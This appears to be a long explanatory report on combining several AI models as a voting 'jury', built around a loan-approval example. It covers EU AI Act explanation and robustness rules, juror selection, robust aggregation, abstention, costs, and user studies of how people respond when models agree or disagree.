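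Suppose the tree supplies the rule "lend after more than five years in the job with no defaults", with a weight of 0.8. The network supplies "refuse if there are no savings", with a weight of 0.7. Our applicant triggers both rules, which conflict, and the tree's rule wins because it has the higher weight. The applicant gets the loan, and the lender can quote the rule that decided it. If both rules had a weight of 0.8, each would defeat the other, leaving two possible sets with one rule in each. The cautious version would then drop both rules and leave the application undecided.

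Abchiche-Mimouni and colleagues prove that the surviving rules never conflict with one another or with the experts' knowledge. The system decides by applying those rules, so they explain its decisions exactly. But the system loses anything the network learned that the extracted rules don't capture.

The cautious version can also discard a lot of useful information. In the tied example, it would drop the network's rule for everyone without savings, even people with a past default, for whom the two rules don't conflict. Because the weights settle each conflict separately, one rule with a weight of 0.81 can override an opposing rule that nine models share at 0.80. A second version counts how many models support each rule, but only to break ties. The proposal is a three-page abstract with no experiments, so there is no evidence about its accuracy or how often it would leave a case undecided.

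### What a refused applicant is owed

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems. If such a decision significantly affects someone, and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that made it for an explanation. The organisation must explain what role the AI system played and give "the main elements of the decision taken". The Act's high-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness.

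The right to an explanation also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use these systems. A lender that passed split votes to a loan officer could therefore still owe an explanation.

Article 86 sets no special rule for systems that combine several models. An explanation of the system's role should presumably cover the fact that three models voted and how the lender combined their votes. The main elements of the decision are harder to identify. Averaged attributions are suitable if the lender averages probabilities, but for a majority vote they may include a feature that made no difference to the outcome. The lender could instead explain each vote to refuse separately, although those explanations may have little in common.

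The lender can also state the smallest change that would have reversed the joint verdict. Suppose an applicant has four years in the job, a clean record, a home and no savings. The tree refuses because of the short time in the job, the score approves at exactly 6 points, and the network refuses because of the missing savings. More than five years in the job would change the tree's vote, and savings would change the network's. Either change alone would produce a majority for lending, which the lender can confirm by running the altered application through all three models. The applicant then knows what to change, but the explanation may not cover the decision fully enough to satisfy Article 86.

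The right under Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date when the Act became generally applicable according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, but not Article 86. The postponed rules now apply to credit scoring and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027.

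Few refused applicants are likely to benefit before December 2027, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is among those postponed. The European Union also exempted systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private lender that started using its jury in 2026 and left it unchanged might never have to give an explanation under Article 86. Replacing a juror or changing the voting rule could end the exemption if it counted as a significant change.

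## Choosing jurors, handling faulty ones and paying for them

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that if jurors' errors are independent, the best jury of a given size for yes-or-no questions consists of the most accurate models available. When errors are correlated, a jury that includes less accurate models can do better. Suppose a lender uses three networks that are each right on 80% of applications but always err on the same ones, so their majority is also right 80% of the time. If the lender replaces two of them with models that are only 75% accurate but err independently, the majority's accuracy rises to 86.3%.

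### A floor under the error rate

Turkmen and colleagues describe shared errors with a Gaussian copula, a statistical tool that links several quantities through bell curves. Each juror gets a hidden score on each case and errs when that score falls below a threshold, which they set to match the juror's actual error rate. If every pair of jurors is equally correlated, the score is:

hidden score = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × the juror's own noise

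*U* has one value per case, shared by all the jurors, and represents how easy the case is. The correlation between two jurors' hidden scores is ρ, which is higher than the correlation between their errors.

When *U* is low enough, every juror is more likely to be wrong than right, and a larger jury only makes a wrong majority more certain. The error rate of an ever-larger jury therefore levels off at:

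Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p) / √ρ)

Here *p* is each juror's accuracy, Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. For jurors that are 80% accurate, the floor is 3.0% when ρ is 0.2 and 18.8% when ρ is 0.9. Among 12 language models answering medical questions, ρ averaged 0.55, which gives a floor of 12.8% for the same juror accuracy. In this model of errors, no other way of combining the votes can do better.

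### Adding the juror with the most new information

The copula explains the limit, but Turkmen and colleagues choose jurors by counting votes on labelled cases. They start with the most informative model, then keep adding the one whose vote most reduces the remaining uncertainty about the right answer. They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a juror's errors don't depend on which answer is right, the reduction is:

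information in the new vote − its overlap with the votes already chosen + the relation between the errors

The table works this out for a lender that has one juror with 80% accuracy and is considering another equally accurate one.

| New juror | Information in its vote | Overlap | Relation between errors | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.278 | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0 |
| Independent errors | 0.278 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.182 |
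| Never wrong on the same case | 0.278 | 0.029 | 0.073 | 0.322 |

A second juror that never makes the same error as the first is the most informative, because the verdict is always right when the two agree. However, they would disagree on 40% of applications, where the lender could only guess, so accuracy would stay at 80% until a third juror settled the ties.

### How much selection gains

Turkmen and colleagues turned 4,183 multiple-choice medical questions into 8,366 true-or-false ones. They used 80% of these to choose jurors and to record which answer was more often right for each pattern of votes, then tested the juries on the rest. They did the same with 13 models and 10,000 general-knowledge questions.

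The first four models selected by accuracy for the medical jury were all from OpenAI. Selection by information produced a jury with two of those, GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, followed by Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It excluded GPT-4o, which was more accurate than each of the last three but closely correlated with the other OpenAI models. The next table gives the error rates.

| Jurors | Medical, by accuracy | Medical, by information | General, by accuracy | General, by information |
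|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 3 | 17.4% | 16.4% | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 16.3% | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| All | 18.8% | 18.8% | 17.1% | 17.1% |

Five well-chosen jurors beat the best single model by less than one percentage point, while the full pool of 12 did worse than that model. This is partly because 12 jurors can vote in 4,096 patterns, and about 6,700 cases are too few to learn the right answer for each. But the full pool also did worse than the best model when its votes were combined using log-odds weights, which don't require learning an answer for each pattern. On film reviews, where the models were already 91–96% accurate and ρ averaged 0.90, the differences between selection methods were within the noise.

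Choosing jurors mainly for dissimilarity was worse. It added a small Llama model that was only 66% accurate, and a three-member jury chosen this way had an error rate of 23.1% under majority voting.

A lender with a small pool of models can have a computer try every possible jury instead of choosing one step by step. Twelve models, for example, make only 792 possible juries of five. The lender would then need to test the winner on fresh loans. Measuring the all-wrong rate (how often every model is wrong about the same loan) beforehand would show whether there is enough to gain from a jury.

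### When a juror breaks

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studied panels of language models that score texts. When the scoring software cannot read a model's reply, it records a zero. Across 13 models, this happened to 0.6% of replies on one dataset and 3.4% on another, where 33% of the smallest model's replies were unreadable.

An average takes faulty scores at face value. If two jurors put an applicant's risk at 30% and a fault makes the third return 3,000%, the average is 1,020%. In general, with *N* jurors:

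bias of the average = (1/N) × Σ αᵢ(mᵢ − truth)

Here αᵢ is how often juror *i* is faulty and mᵢ is its average score when it is. A larger jury reduces the effect of a faulty score, but a score far enough outside the permitted scale can still move the average by any amount. A range check would catch such scores, including the 3,000%. A faulty score between 0% and 100% can move a three-juror average by at most 33 points.

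RoPoLL, short for "robust panel of LLM judges", replaces the average with the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the jurors' scores. For a single number such as a risk, this is the ordinary median, or 30% in the example. When jurors score several qualities at once, a program finds it as follows:

1. Start from the average.
2. Give each juror a weight of one divided by its distance from the current estimate.
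3. Take the weighted average as the new estimate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimate settles.

Suppose a text deserves 2.5 out of 5 for both accuracy and clarity. Two sound jurors give it (3, 3) and (2, 2), and a faulty one gives it (0, 5). Both faulty scores are within the scale, so a range check wouldn't catch them. The average is (1.67, 3.33), which is 1.18 points from the deserved scores. Taking the median of each quality separately gives (2, 3), which is 0.71 points away. The geometric median is (2.21, 2.79), which is 0.41 points away.

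Acharya and colleagues tested three-member panels by replacing some of the real scores with invented faults. Their error measure penalises large misses most heavily. On a dataset with a scale from 0 to 4, they found:

- with random extreme scores at a rate of 30%, the geometric median's error was 1.18 and the average's about 1.45;
- with enormous out-of-scale scores at a rate of 40%, the errors were about 9.2 and 4,951.

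The geometric median's error in the second test was 540 times smaller, but at 9.2 on a four-point scale, it was still too large for the result to be useful. At a 40% fault rate, two or more of the three jurors are faulty in 35% of cases, and the geometric median can fail when most jurors are faulty.

The method helped little when the faulty scores were all zeros, although that was the fault the researchers had seen in practice. Software can also recognise an unreadable reply and leave it out. Without added faults, the geometric median's error was typically about 1% higher than the average's, and at most 6.4% higher. That is a small increase in exchange for protection against faulty scores, but the method helped most against faults that the researchers had made up.

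### The lone juror who is right

A robust average protects against a faulty minority by staying close to the majority, so it keeps any error that most jurors share. Rao and Callison-Burch took the median verdict of three more expensive language models on 83 cases where the decision model Jev was confidently wrong. The median repeated Jev's error on 82 of them.

For the same reason, a robust average can discard a lone juror that is right. In an earlier example, three models put an applicant's risk at 35%, 40% and 95%. The average of 56.7% leads to a refusal, while the median of 40% leads to a loan. The median prevents a mistake if the network's 95% came from a fault, but it discards the only warning if the network detected a real danger that the simpler models can't detect. The three numbers are the same either way, so a lender would need to check the network separately or refer the case to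 a loan officer.

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) recommends letting a minority of jurors reject an output. Its 14 language models checked whether other models' outputs were valid and approved them too readily. With a majority vote, the largest error for any of the six models with human-checked outputs was 14.8%. It fell to 2.8% when four objections were enough to reject an output, after some repair of the data.

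A veto works well there because an objection from a juror that rarely objects is strong evidence. With more balanced jurors, a veto would wrongly block many good cases. If three independent jurors were each right 80% of the time and any one could block a loan, the lender would refuse 99.2% of defaulters but approve only 51.2% of good borrowers.

### When to give no verdict

A jury can also abstain and pass the case to a person. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, describe the trade-off with three measures:

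- yield is the share of all questions that get an answer;
- accuracy is the share of all questions that get a right answer;
- trust is the share of the given answers that are right.

Requiring more votes for an answer cannot raise yield or accuracy, but it often raises trust. When 50 copies of a Llama model solved multiplication problems, trust rose from 61% under the loosest rule to 88% under the strictest.

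Stricter voting rules make verdicts less accurate on questions with a tempting wrong answer. If three independent jurors each choose that answer 60% of the time and the right one otherwise, 35.2% of majority verdicts are right, compared with 22.9% of unanimous verdicts.

The next table compares simple majority with unanimity for 1,000 loan applications and three jurors, each 80% accurate. The rows for correlated jurors use the same assumptions as Liu's formula for shared errors.

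| Rule | Error correlation | Cases decided | Errors let through | Cases sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0 | 1,000 | 104 | 0 |
| Unanimity | 0 | 520 | 8 | 480 |
| Majority | 0.4 | 1,000 | 175 | 0 |
| Unanimity | 0.4 | 712 | 68 | 288 |

Correlated jurors agree more often, so they refer fewer cases to loan officers, but 9.6% of their unanimous verdicts are wrong, compared with 1.5% for independent jurors. On the split cases, the majority would have been right 80% of the time with independent jurors and 63% with correlated ones. Referral reduces errors only if the loan officers are right more often than the majority would have been.

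With three jurors and a yes-or-no question, at least two always agree, so a two-vote threshold never produces an abstention. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) notes that such a threshold also lets every unanimous error through. It instead uses conformal prediction, which combines the jurors' probabilities and lists every answer above a cut-off. The system acts only if the list contains a single answer. The cut-off is set using labelled past cases so that the list includes the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%.

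That rate is an average over all cases, and it holds only if new cases resemble the old ones. If 40% of the lists contained both "lend" and "refuse", those lists could never be wrong. All the errors, up to 5% of cases, would then fall among the 60% where the system acts, so up to 8.3% of its decisions would be wrong. The system would still act on confident errors that all the jurors share.

Disagreement may not be the best reason to abstain. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) tested groups of five networks that predicted a number and a range for it. On 18 of 20 tabular datasets, choosing which predictions to keep by the width of the range worked better than choosing by how closely the networks agreed. A component trained to decide which predictions to accept did better than disagreement on all 20. However, the five networks were of the same type, and disagreement might be more informative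 in a mixed jury.

### Does disagreement reveal unfamiliar cases?

Mc Guire and colleagues propose using a lack of consensus among networks to recognise inputs unlike anything in the training data. A classifier normally has to choose one of its known classes, even for an object that belongs to none of them. If many networks have learned different features, they should agree on familiar objects but choose different classes for unfamiliar ones.

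To make the networks differ, a program chose their layers and training settings at random, and each network trained on a random fifth of CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. Each network also classified several altered copies of every test image. The researchers tested the eight herds on 300 images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes.

| Test images | All eight herds gave the same label | No joint label |
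|---|---|---|
| 300 familiar | 134 | 166 |
| 300 unfamiliar | 15 | 285 |

Each herd alone labelled between 38 and 47 of the unfamiliar images, but requiring all eight to agree reduced this to 15. Mc Guire and colleagues judged that only four of those 15 were real errors, because the two datasets share some content, such as vehicles.

Agreement was therefore a fairly good sign that an image was familiar, but disagreement was a much weaker sign that it was unfamiliar. If 1% of incoming images were unfamiliar, only about 1.7% of the images without a joint label would be unfamiliar. The rest would be ordinary images that the herds couldn't agree on.

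The evidence is also thin. Even with no errors among the 134 joint labels for familiar images, the true error rate could be as high as about 2.2%. The published "I don't know" counts leave 92 familiar and 85 unfamiliar images unaccounted for, possibly those that only some herds labelled. Mc Guire and colleagues didn't compare the herds with a simpler check, such as rejecting images when a single network has low confidence. They acknowledge that the method still rejects too many inputs.

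The idea would work less well for the loan jury. An applicant with an unusual source of income might be unlike any past borrower, but the tree and the points score don't use the source of income. They would give the applicant the same result as anyone else with the same answers, and all three models could easily agree.

### What a jury costs to run

A jury's computing cost is the sum of its jurors' costs. For the loan jury, the tree and the score cost almost nothing, so the network accounts for nearly all of the total. Language models are much more expensive, and an extra vote may add little accuracy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asking a small Qwen3 model five times instead of once raised accuracy by 1.9 points.

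A lender can reduce the number of calls by running two jurors first and the third only if they disagree. The verdict is always the same as in a full majority vote. With three independent jurors that are each 80% accurate, the average number of calls falls from 3 to 2.32. But as in a cascade, the lender can miss a warning. The tree and the score would both approve our applicant, so the network would never run.

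If the jurors run at the same time, the jury takes as long as its slowest juror. Cases sent to people take much longer. At 20 minutes each, the 288 referrals in the abstention table would take 96 hours of staff time, which could easily cost more than the computing.

The work of maintaining and validating a jury grows faster than the number of jurors. The lender needs to measure the errors shared by each pair of jurors, and three jurors form three pairs, while nine form 36. Updating one juror can change its correlation with all the others, so the lender has to test the voting rule and any abstention threshold again, even if the updated model is more accurate. Rare unanimous errors also take many labelled cases to measure. If a lender checks 300 unanimous verdicts and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%.

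Each juror is another component that can fail. If every juror gave an unreadable reply 3.4% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of three would do so on 9.9% of cases. A majority rule can still decide if the other two agree, but a strict unanimity rule has to refer every such case. The jurors may also share components. If the system that supplies repayment records marks everyone's record as clean, all three models receive the same false information. A fault in the program that combines the votes can also spoil every verdict, however good the jurors are.

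### Redundancy under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans." For credit scoring, these requirements have been postponed until December 2027.

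Article 15 allows technical redundancy but doesn't require it, and doesn't mention juries or voting. A jury could plausibly count as technical redundancy if it kept working when one model failed, or if it passed cases to a loan officer when too few models responded. But a spare model that makes the same mistakes as the main one protects only against outages. Article 15 also requires providers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. For a jury, that should mean the accuracy of the joint verdict, which a provider can't work out from the members' individual accuracies.

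## How people use agreement and disagreement among models

Often a loan officer or a doctor sees a jury's output and then makes the final decision. In those cases, the jury helps only if that person responds sensibly both when the models agree and when they disagree.

### Two ways to show a jury's output

A lender could show the loan officer only the joint verdict. For our applicant, the screen would say "lend", perhaps with a note that the vote was two to one. Or it could show each juror's verdict, with its reasons and known weaknesses:

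| Juror | Verdict | Main reason | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Lend | Seven years in the job, no defaults | Ignores savings |
| Points score | Lend | 7 points, one above the threshold | Values a clean record equally with or without savings |
| Network | Refuse | No savings, according to SHAP | Nobody can read its decision rule |

On the second screen, the officer can see why the network disagreed and could ask the applicant for bank statements. But the officer also has more to read and can find support for either decision.

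### MEDLEY

*Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2026) proposes the second design for medicine. MEDLEY is a framework developed at Karolinska Institutet in Sweden in which several models assess the same patient. The doctor can see the majority view and the dissenting ones, with notes on each model's training data and limitations. Abtahi and colleagues treat a model's bias as a possible specialism, because a model trained in one region may be better at recognising diseases that are common there. They would also keep diagnoses that a model may have made up, as hypotheses for the doctor to check.

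They built a demonstration with more than 30 language models and 12 invented patients. Each model suggested possible diagnoses, and a program sorted them by how many models had suggested them:

- primary, from at least 30% of the models;
- alternative, from 10% to 29%;
- minority, from fewer than 10%.

In another step, a single model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet by default) combined the results into a report, so it influenced how all the other models' answers appeared.

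The demonstration showed that such a system can run within minutes, and that agreement on the leading diagnosis varied from 48% to 95% between patients. It didn't test whether the diagnoses were right, and no doctors used the system. The benefits that Abtahi and colleagues list, such as earlier diagnosis and less blind trust in AI, are still hypothetical.

Some results also count against the idea that a model's origin shows what it specializes in. In an interview for Karolinska Institutet's *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026), Abtahi describes a model trained on Eastern Mediterranean data that noticed a genetic disease all the others had missed. This seems to match a four-model illustration in the paper rather than the results of the demonstration. In the demonstration, 63% of the models identified familial Mediterranean fever, and European models mentioned it less often than American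 ones (2.0 versus 5.6 times per model).

The cases with the most agreement are puzzling too. In all five cases where at least 85% of the models agreed, the leading diagnosis in the results table differs from the disease in the case's name. For example, 95% agreed on heart failure in the sarcoidosis case, and 90% on post-traumatic stress disorder in the Wilson's disease case. If the names are the intended diagnoses, the models agreed most when they missed the underlying disease. But Abtahi and colleagues describe these as well-established diagnoses with high consensus, so the table may be mislabelled.

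To the doctor, MEDLEY would often look like the single-verdict design. Abtahi told Karolinska Institutet that the default screen would show only the consensus and how uncertain it is, to avoid overloading the doctor. Dissenting diagnoses would appear on request. That seems sensible for routine cases, but the doctor would see the least detail when the models all make the same mistake.

### Robot faces at Hasselt University

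Researchers at Hasselt University in Belgium have worked on how to show users the differences between models. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Model Multiplicity in Interactive Software Systems*, Luyten, Eerlings and colleagues call their approach "many simultaneous expert advisors" and suggest that the advisors could include both black boxes and interpretable models. They warn that conflicting answers may confuse people and reduce their trust.

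*AI-Spectra* (Eerlings, Vanbrabant and colleagues, 2024) presents a dashboard for comparing the answers of neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network appears as a robot face above the digit it chose, so the tallest stack shows the most popular answer. Its features show how the network was trained. For example, the number of eyes gives the number of hidden layers, and their colour shows how many of the training images had inverted colours. Red cheeks mean low confidence.

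In one example, every network recognised an ordinary image of a 3, but they gave different answers when its colours were inverted. One network confidently answered 8, although it had trained on hardly any inverted images. The face shows this lack of relevant training, which a plain vote count would not. But the network with the most training on inverted images answered 1, with low confidence, so a user who simply chose the network with the most relevant training would also have been wrong.

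The faces show how a network was trained but not why it gave a particular answer. Eerlings and colleagues demonstrated the dashboard without testing it on users, and they have not yet added interpretable models.

### Jury learning

An earlier system, jury learning, preserves disagreement between people. Classifiers for tasks such as detecting toxic comments learn from labels provided by people who often disagree, and an ordinary classifier learns mainly the majority's view. In 2022, Gordon and colleagues instead trained a model to predict how each annotator would label a new comment. The user chooses the mix of people on the jury, such as how many should be women, and the system predicts their labels and combines them into a verdict. In a field test, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the classifications.

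The jurors in this system are simulated people, and one model predicts all their answers. Their disagreement reflects different opinions about what is toxic, so there may be no single right answer. In the loan jury, the jurors are separate models and the applicant will either repay or default, so a split vote means at least one model is wrong.

### Do several advisers improve decisions?

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), the best recent test of several AI advisers, found a modest benefit. In the study, 260 people made 50 predictions each, with advice from one, three or five decision trees. Depending on their group, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. They answered first, then saw each tree's prediction with a short explanation and could change their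 answer. Each tree was right in exactly 70% of cases.

On the income task, people's final answers were right 73.7% of the time with three trees and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three trees and 64% with one. Accuracy with three trees and with one did not differ significantly on the reoffending task, and five trees were not significantly better than one on any task. A majority vote of three independent trees would have been right 78.4% of the time, though trees trained on the same data probably share errors. Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier research in which simple averaging or voting was usually more accurate than people's own choices based on the same advice.

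The advisers were readable decision trees, but instead of the trees themselves, participants read explanations that GPT-4o had written from each tree's three most important SHAP attributions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether people benefit from following a model's whole decision rule. In another test with 88 people, giving the three advisers names, faces and a conversational tone made no significant difference to accuracy.

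*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports an experiment in which second opinions didn't significantly change people's accuracy. In this experiment, the paper's first, 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from a model that was right on 15 of them. Some participants also saw another person's opinion on every review. These opinions reduced over-reliance (following the model when it is wrong) but increased under-reliance (rejecting the model when it is right).

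The second opinions affected over-reliance more than under-reliance, but the two effects could cancel out because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong. Suppose a second opinion makes people 12 percentage points more likely to reject wrong advice and 4 points more likely to reject right advice. Over 20 reviews, the model would be wrong on 5 and right on 15, so people would gain 0.12 × 5 = 0.6 right answers and lose 0.04 × 15 = 0.6.

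In a second experiment with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinions came from another AI model. This made no significant difference, but the opinions were the same human judgments as before, so the experiment tested only the effect of the label. Two of the four groups with second opinions were significantly less accurate than the group without any.

Two features of these experiments make the results less discouraging for juries. First, some of the second opinions were poor. In one group they agreed with the model on only 30% of reviews, so they could have been right on at most 55% (that 30% plus the 25% the model got wrong). Second, half the participants in the first experiment finished within 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds per review, though each review had at least 280 words. People who skim a review have little basis for deciding which of two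 opinions is right.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a study that split one AI's advice by type of data. The way the advice was presented changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. The AI was right 75% of the time, and when people overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

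The closest test of a mixed jury comes from a doctoral thesis at Brunel University London. *A User-Centric Exploration of Transparency, Explanations, and Trust* (Elahi, 2023) combined a decision tree, a nearest-neighbours model, a neural network and two other models. The 35 participants used details such as price and safety to judge whether each of 16 cars was acceptable. They then saw a prediction from either one model or all five, and could change their answer. Half the predictions were deliberately wrong. Participants followed wrong predictions in 19.3% of cases with five models and 33.6% with one.

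This result supports showing split votes, but it doesn't show how people respond to unanimous errors. The five models were right whenever they all agreed, and the majority was wrong whenever they split, so participants who saw wrong advice from the jury always saw at least one model disagree with it. The comparison also rests on only eight cars, four for each type of advice, and the cars may have differed in difficulty.

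Explanations made almost no difference to how often people followed wrong advice. With the jury, people followed it 14 times out of 70 when they saw explanations and 13 times when they didn't. With a single model, they followed it 23 times with explanations and 24 times without.

### Trust in unanimous advice

When jurors tend to make the same errors, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, so people may trust a unanimous jury too much. Tsuchiya and Baba's results give some support for this. The table shows what participants did when their first answer differed from the advice. With three trees, the advice was the majority's answer.

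| Task | Participants' response | One tree | Three trees, split | Three trees, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 49% | 60% | 21% |
| Income | Switched to right advice | 59% | 46% | 90% |
| Reoffending | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 73% | 75% | 42% |
| Reoffending | Switched to right advice | 36% | 31% | 54% |
| Dating | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 56% | 65% | 32% |
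| Dating | Switched to right advice | 42% | 37% | 59% |

People were more likely to accept the models' advice when the models all agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong. On the income task, participants whose first answer was right gave up that answer about four times out of five when all three trees were wrong.

On the income task, participants who disagreed with unanimous trees switched to the trees' answer 84% of the time, but ended up right only 57% of the time. These averages suggest that the trees were right in only about half of these disagreements. This estimate is rough but plausible, because people and trees mostly agree on the easy cases. A loan officer who has already studied an application and disagrees with a unanimous jury should therefore trust it less than its overall record suggests.

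Participants switched answers less often when one of the five trees agreed with them. On the reoffending task, they switched 38% of the time when four trees disagreed with their answer, compared with 67% when all five did. But switching less often didn't lead to better decisions. After these disagreements, participants' final answers were right 37% of the time when four trees had disagreed with them and 67% when all five had. When the trees split three to two, the advice didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, and participants became less confident on two of them.

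Lu and colleagues found no sign that agreement increases trust. People who saw a second opinion that matched the model's were no more likely to follow the model than people who saw no second opinion, and they were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. They may have become wary after seeing the model and the second opinion disagree on other reviews. Two matching opinions are also less convincing than three or five, so the experiments don't necessarily conflict.

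### Choosing the juror that suits

When a jury splits on a yes-or-no question, at least one model's answer matches what the person already thinks. A loan officer can cite the network's output to justify refusing our applicant or the tree's to justify lending, whichever they already wanted to do.

Elahi interviewed nine of the participants about what they did when the models disagreed. Some followed the majority or the plainest explanation. Others preferred a model that supported their existing beliefs, and some kept their first answer. A few reconsidered after working out why the models differed. This suggests that some people pick the explanation that suits them, but nine interviews can't show how common this is or whether it leads to worse decisions.

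Tsuchiya and Baba's figures are also consistent with this worry. On the income task, people switched to the majority's answer 44% of the time when one of the three trees took their side, compared with 84% when none did. But a split vote is also a good reason for caution, and the experiment can't separate the two motives. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* also notes, in its review of earlier research, that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. An officer who already wants to lend might therefore not notice that the tree ignores savings.

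### Time and effort

More opinions take longer to read, and the extra time may not improve the decision. In Lu and colleagues' first experiment, people took significantly longer to decide when the second opinions agreed with the model about half the time or less, and they were no more accurate. They were more confident in their correct decisions when the opinions disagreed with the model most often. Tsuchiya and Baba didn't compare decision times. One of Elahi's participants found seeing all five models at once overwhelming, but others welcomed the range of opinions.

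Showing second opinions only on request may keep them from slowing people's decisions. In Lu and colleagues' third experiment, with 336 people, this option didn't increase decision time. Across all participants, over-reliance still fell and under-reliance still rose. Among those who asked for at least one opinion, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance, but only when the opinions usually agreed with the model. These people had chosen to ask, so they may have been more careful from the start.

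This partly supports MEDLEY's plan to reveal dissent on request, but the plan depends on people knowing when to ask. If the officer saw only "lend" for our applicant, they would have little reason to look further. With a short note that the network rejected the application because of missing savings, the officer would know within seconds what to check.
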